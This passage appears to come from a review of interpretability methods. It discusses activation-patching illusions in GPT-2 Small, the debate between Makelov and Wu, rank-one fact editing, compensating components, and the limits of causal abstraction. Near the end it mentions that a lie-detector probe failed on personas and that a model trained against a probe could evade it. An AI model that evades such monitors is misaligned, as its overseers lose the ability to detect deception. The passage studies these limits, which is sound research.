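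Now $b$ is 1, a value that no ordinary input produces, and the output changes. The two runs differ only in $a$, which has no effect on the output, but the patch converts that difference into a change in $b$. Makelov and colleagues call $a$ *causally disconnected* and $b$ *dormant*.

The result can look exactly like a real discovery. Makelov and colleagues add a coordinate $c$ that carries the signal. For an input $x$, the activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2b + c$, which equals $x$. Patching from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = -1$ gives:

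| Patched direction | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $a$ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $b$ alone | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $a$ and $b$ together, along (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| $c$ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The outputs in the last two rows are the same, although only $c$ carries the signal when nobody intervenes.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which John's name appears twice and the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part.

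They used DAS, the method that learns directions from swaps, to train one direction in the hidden activations of that feed-forward network and another in the running sum of the layers' outputs up to that point. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and a larger one means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

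| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction within it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running sum | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction within it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward network removed nearly half of the preference, but patching the entire activation, which includes that direction, had no useful effect. Deleting the part of the direction that later computations ignore also removed most of the effect, which should not happen if the direction is faithful. The direction in the running sum passed a similar check, with 127.5% of its effect remaining.

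DAS could find many misleading directions in the feed-forward network's hidden layer. The layer has 3,072 coordinates but writes its result into only 768, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Another possible reading is that the feed-forward network really carries two name signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

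### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that the effect exists but regard it as an ordinary fact about distributed representations. They see no reason why the variation in a model's activations should avoid directions that later layers ignore. Even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part, they argue, so having one can't be a sign of illusion.

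They support this with the small network above, where deleting the disconnected part of $c$, the coordinate everyone agrees is genuine, removes most of $c$'s effect. When the original input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5. The test for illusions would therefore wrongly reject $c$.

The calculation depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues delete part of a direction and patch along the shorter vector that remains, without restoring its length to 1. If the vector has length 1, as the patching formula assumes, the output reaches 5 and $c$ passes, but so does the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)$. Both pass because the network has only one output number, so only one direction affects it, and deleting the disconnected part of either vector leaves that direction. We can't tell from this small network whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward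 layer, which has 768 outputs, is a more meaningful case.

Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone could describe the small network with rotated coordinates, and then the "illusory" direction would be the one that carries the signal. They reply that doing the same in GPT-2 would mean mixing the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch changes 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they see as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the model's behaviour barely changes.

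GPT-2 started well above 50%, however, preferring the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% reduction in the log-odds would lower that to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several components usually contribute to the same answer and three effects of that size would be enough to change it.

The two groups agree on the practical matter more than their terms suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found name position in the running sum (70% of answers changed) and hardly at all in the feed-forward network (4%). The name "illusion" is unfair if the question is whether someone *can* control the model through a direction, because that control is real. But a successful patch isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Patching the whole component as a comparison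 takes little extra work and would have exposed the problem here.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The same issue arises when researchers try to find where a model stores a fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to locate facts in particular layers and then edited the weights there. Makelov and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits work whether or not the fact is stored in the weights being changed, so a successful edit does not confirm that patching found the right place.

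The subspace illusion offers an explanation. These edits add a *rank-one* matrix to a weight matrix $W$, which means that they add one fixed vector to the output, scaled by how strongly the input matches another fixed vector $u$. Let $h$ be the activation for the prompt, $v$ a patching direction, and $k$ the size of the patch. Choose $u$ so that $u^\top h = k$. Then

$$(W + W v\, u^\top)\,h = Wh + k\,Wv = W(h + k v)$$

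The edited weights give the same result for this prompt as the patch. If the patch works through a dormant pathway, so does the edit, and neither shows that the layer held the fact.

Wu and colleagues criticise the supporting experiment because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained that way may do no more than produce one particular answer. This is a good objection to any claim about how the model normally recalls facts, but a weaker one to the explanation of editing, because an editor who changes one fact is also fitting one particular answer.

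Other failures of editing support the same conclusion. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which editing a fact often failed to change the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend learning French before a visit. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edits stopped working when the question was reworded.

None of this shows that patching located the facts wrongly. It shows that a successful edit can't confirm the location.

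### When other components compensate

Removal can mislead in the opposite direction, because removing a component that the model uses may not change its output. Deletions are often incomplete, as the grammar experiments showed, and even after a complete deletion, other components may take over. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study of large language models by McGrath and colleagues, who found that when they disabled one component, later components that normally did little on the task became active and made up for the loss.

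*Representation in large language models* compares redundant causes to lightning and a grease fire that set a house alight at the same time. Preventing either one would not have saved the house, but that doesn't mean it played no part. A backup component is slightly different, because it acts only when the usual one fails. In both cases, removing one cause at a time can wrongly suggest that the removed cause had no effect.

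The obvious remedy is to remove components together, since a model can be rerun as often as necessary, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Holding the later components at their values from the original run, so that they can't respond to the removal, takes less computation. This measures the direct effect of the missing component but misses any effect that normally passes through the components held fixed.

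A signal can be spread too widely for any single component to matter. Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of one GPT-2 layer to carry the position of the repeated name. Patching any one head changed 0% of answers, while patching along a direction in the heads' combined output changed about 48%.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

DAS looks for variables along directions or in flat subspaces, but a model might store a variable in a more complicated form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that lifting DAS's restriction to allow for such forms leads to a serious problem.

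*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind DAS. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one, and a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as a good description if swapping a variable between two runs changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts. The map need not be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm.

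An invented example shows how a map can do this. A network receives two bits, $p$ and $q$, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. At one point in the network, the activation is different for each of the four inputs. Under algorithm A, the network has stored the two bits by this point but not yet compared them. Under algorithm B, it has already computed $d$, which is 1 if the bits differ, and has also kept $p$.

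| Input $(p, q)$ | Activation | Label under A: $(p, q)$ | Label under B: $(d, p)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $h_1$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $h_2$ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | $h_3$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | $h_4$ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

We test A by changing $p$ to 1 for the input (0, 0). The label becomes (1, 0), so the map supplies $h_3$ and the network outputs 1, as A predicts. We test B by changing $d$ to 1 for the same input. The label is again (1, 0), but under B the map supplies $h_2$, and the network outputs 1, as B predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so both algorithms get a perfect score, although the comparison has already happened in only one of them. The swaps don't test whether the network has already made the comparison, because the map only supplies an activation that gives the right output.

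A linear map may miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly, but an unrestricted map will find whatever the researcher proposes. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a map between these extremes. They conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without an assumption about how models encode information.

One response is to justify the assumption by what the model itself can extract from its activations. The format limits in *Use and usability* suggest this approach. Linear maps are a plausible limit because the next step in a network is usually to multiply the activation by a matrix. But later layers are nonlinear, so this argument favours linear maps only for the model's next step.

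Joshi and colleagues argue more broadly that evidence always leaves a set of equivalent explanations, and that researchers should state how small that set needs to be for their purpose. Sorting inputs into two classes requires only that a linear boundary can separate them. Steering requires identifying the right subspace, but not the individual directions inside it. Editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. This approach doesn't determine which maps to allow, but it makes a researcher's assumptions clear.

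Ordinary controls also help. The lookup table above has no entries for new inputs, so testing the map on inputs it was not trained on rules it out. Wu and colleagues ask researchers who use DAS to separate training and test data in the same way. A flexible map could still learn the algorithm during its own training, just as a powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello. It would therefore be sensible to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and to a rival algorithm, because a high score means little if either does as well.

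### What adversarial tests can refute

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Adversarial tests are the most direct way to falsify a claim, but they cannot prove one. A probe that makes no mistakes on 300 randomly drawn examples very probably fails on fewer than 1% of examples drawn in the same way, but this bound doesn't apply to examples drawn differently. On Gemma 4, for example, the follow-up lie detector passed three confounder tests but failed on personas. A probe's test results also may not hold for a model trained against it.

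A failed test can also be ambiguous. It shows that this probe, at this layer and token, does not track the concept on these inputs, but a probe at another layer might do much better, as one of Kumar's did on unfamiliar styles. Even a perfect probe for what the model treats as true will disagree with the facts when the model is mistaken. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions that the assistant answered correctly.

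*Representation in large language models* adds that tracking a correlated property isn't always a fault. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects. A language model could similarly use how widely people believe a statement to estimate whether it is true. A test that separates belief from truth would then show that the estimate is unreliable, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks one. It would be useful to check whether the model's own answers about the same statements also follow popular belief.

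Hard behavioural tests have a similar limit, which the paper illustrates with a driver called Maha. On her way home from work, she collects her children from school, though she has never driven there from where she is. She may have a map, or she may have tried every road, or turned right at every junction in a town where that happens to work. Her success doesn't show which explanation is correct. Failure wouldn't show that she lacked a map either, since the road might have been closed.

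A well-chosen test can still rule out a particular shortcut. BERT, for instance, did well on common datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019) then tested it on sentence pairs where it is wrong to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Under that rule, "the dog chased the cat" would imply "the cat chased the dog". BERT failed, which showed that it had been relying on rules like this one. It would have passed if it had relied on a different shortcut that also worked on the new pairs.
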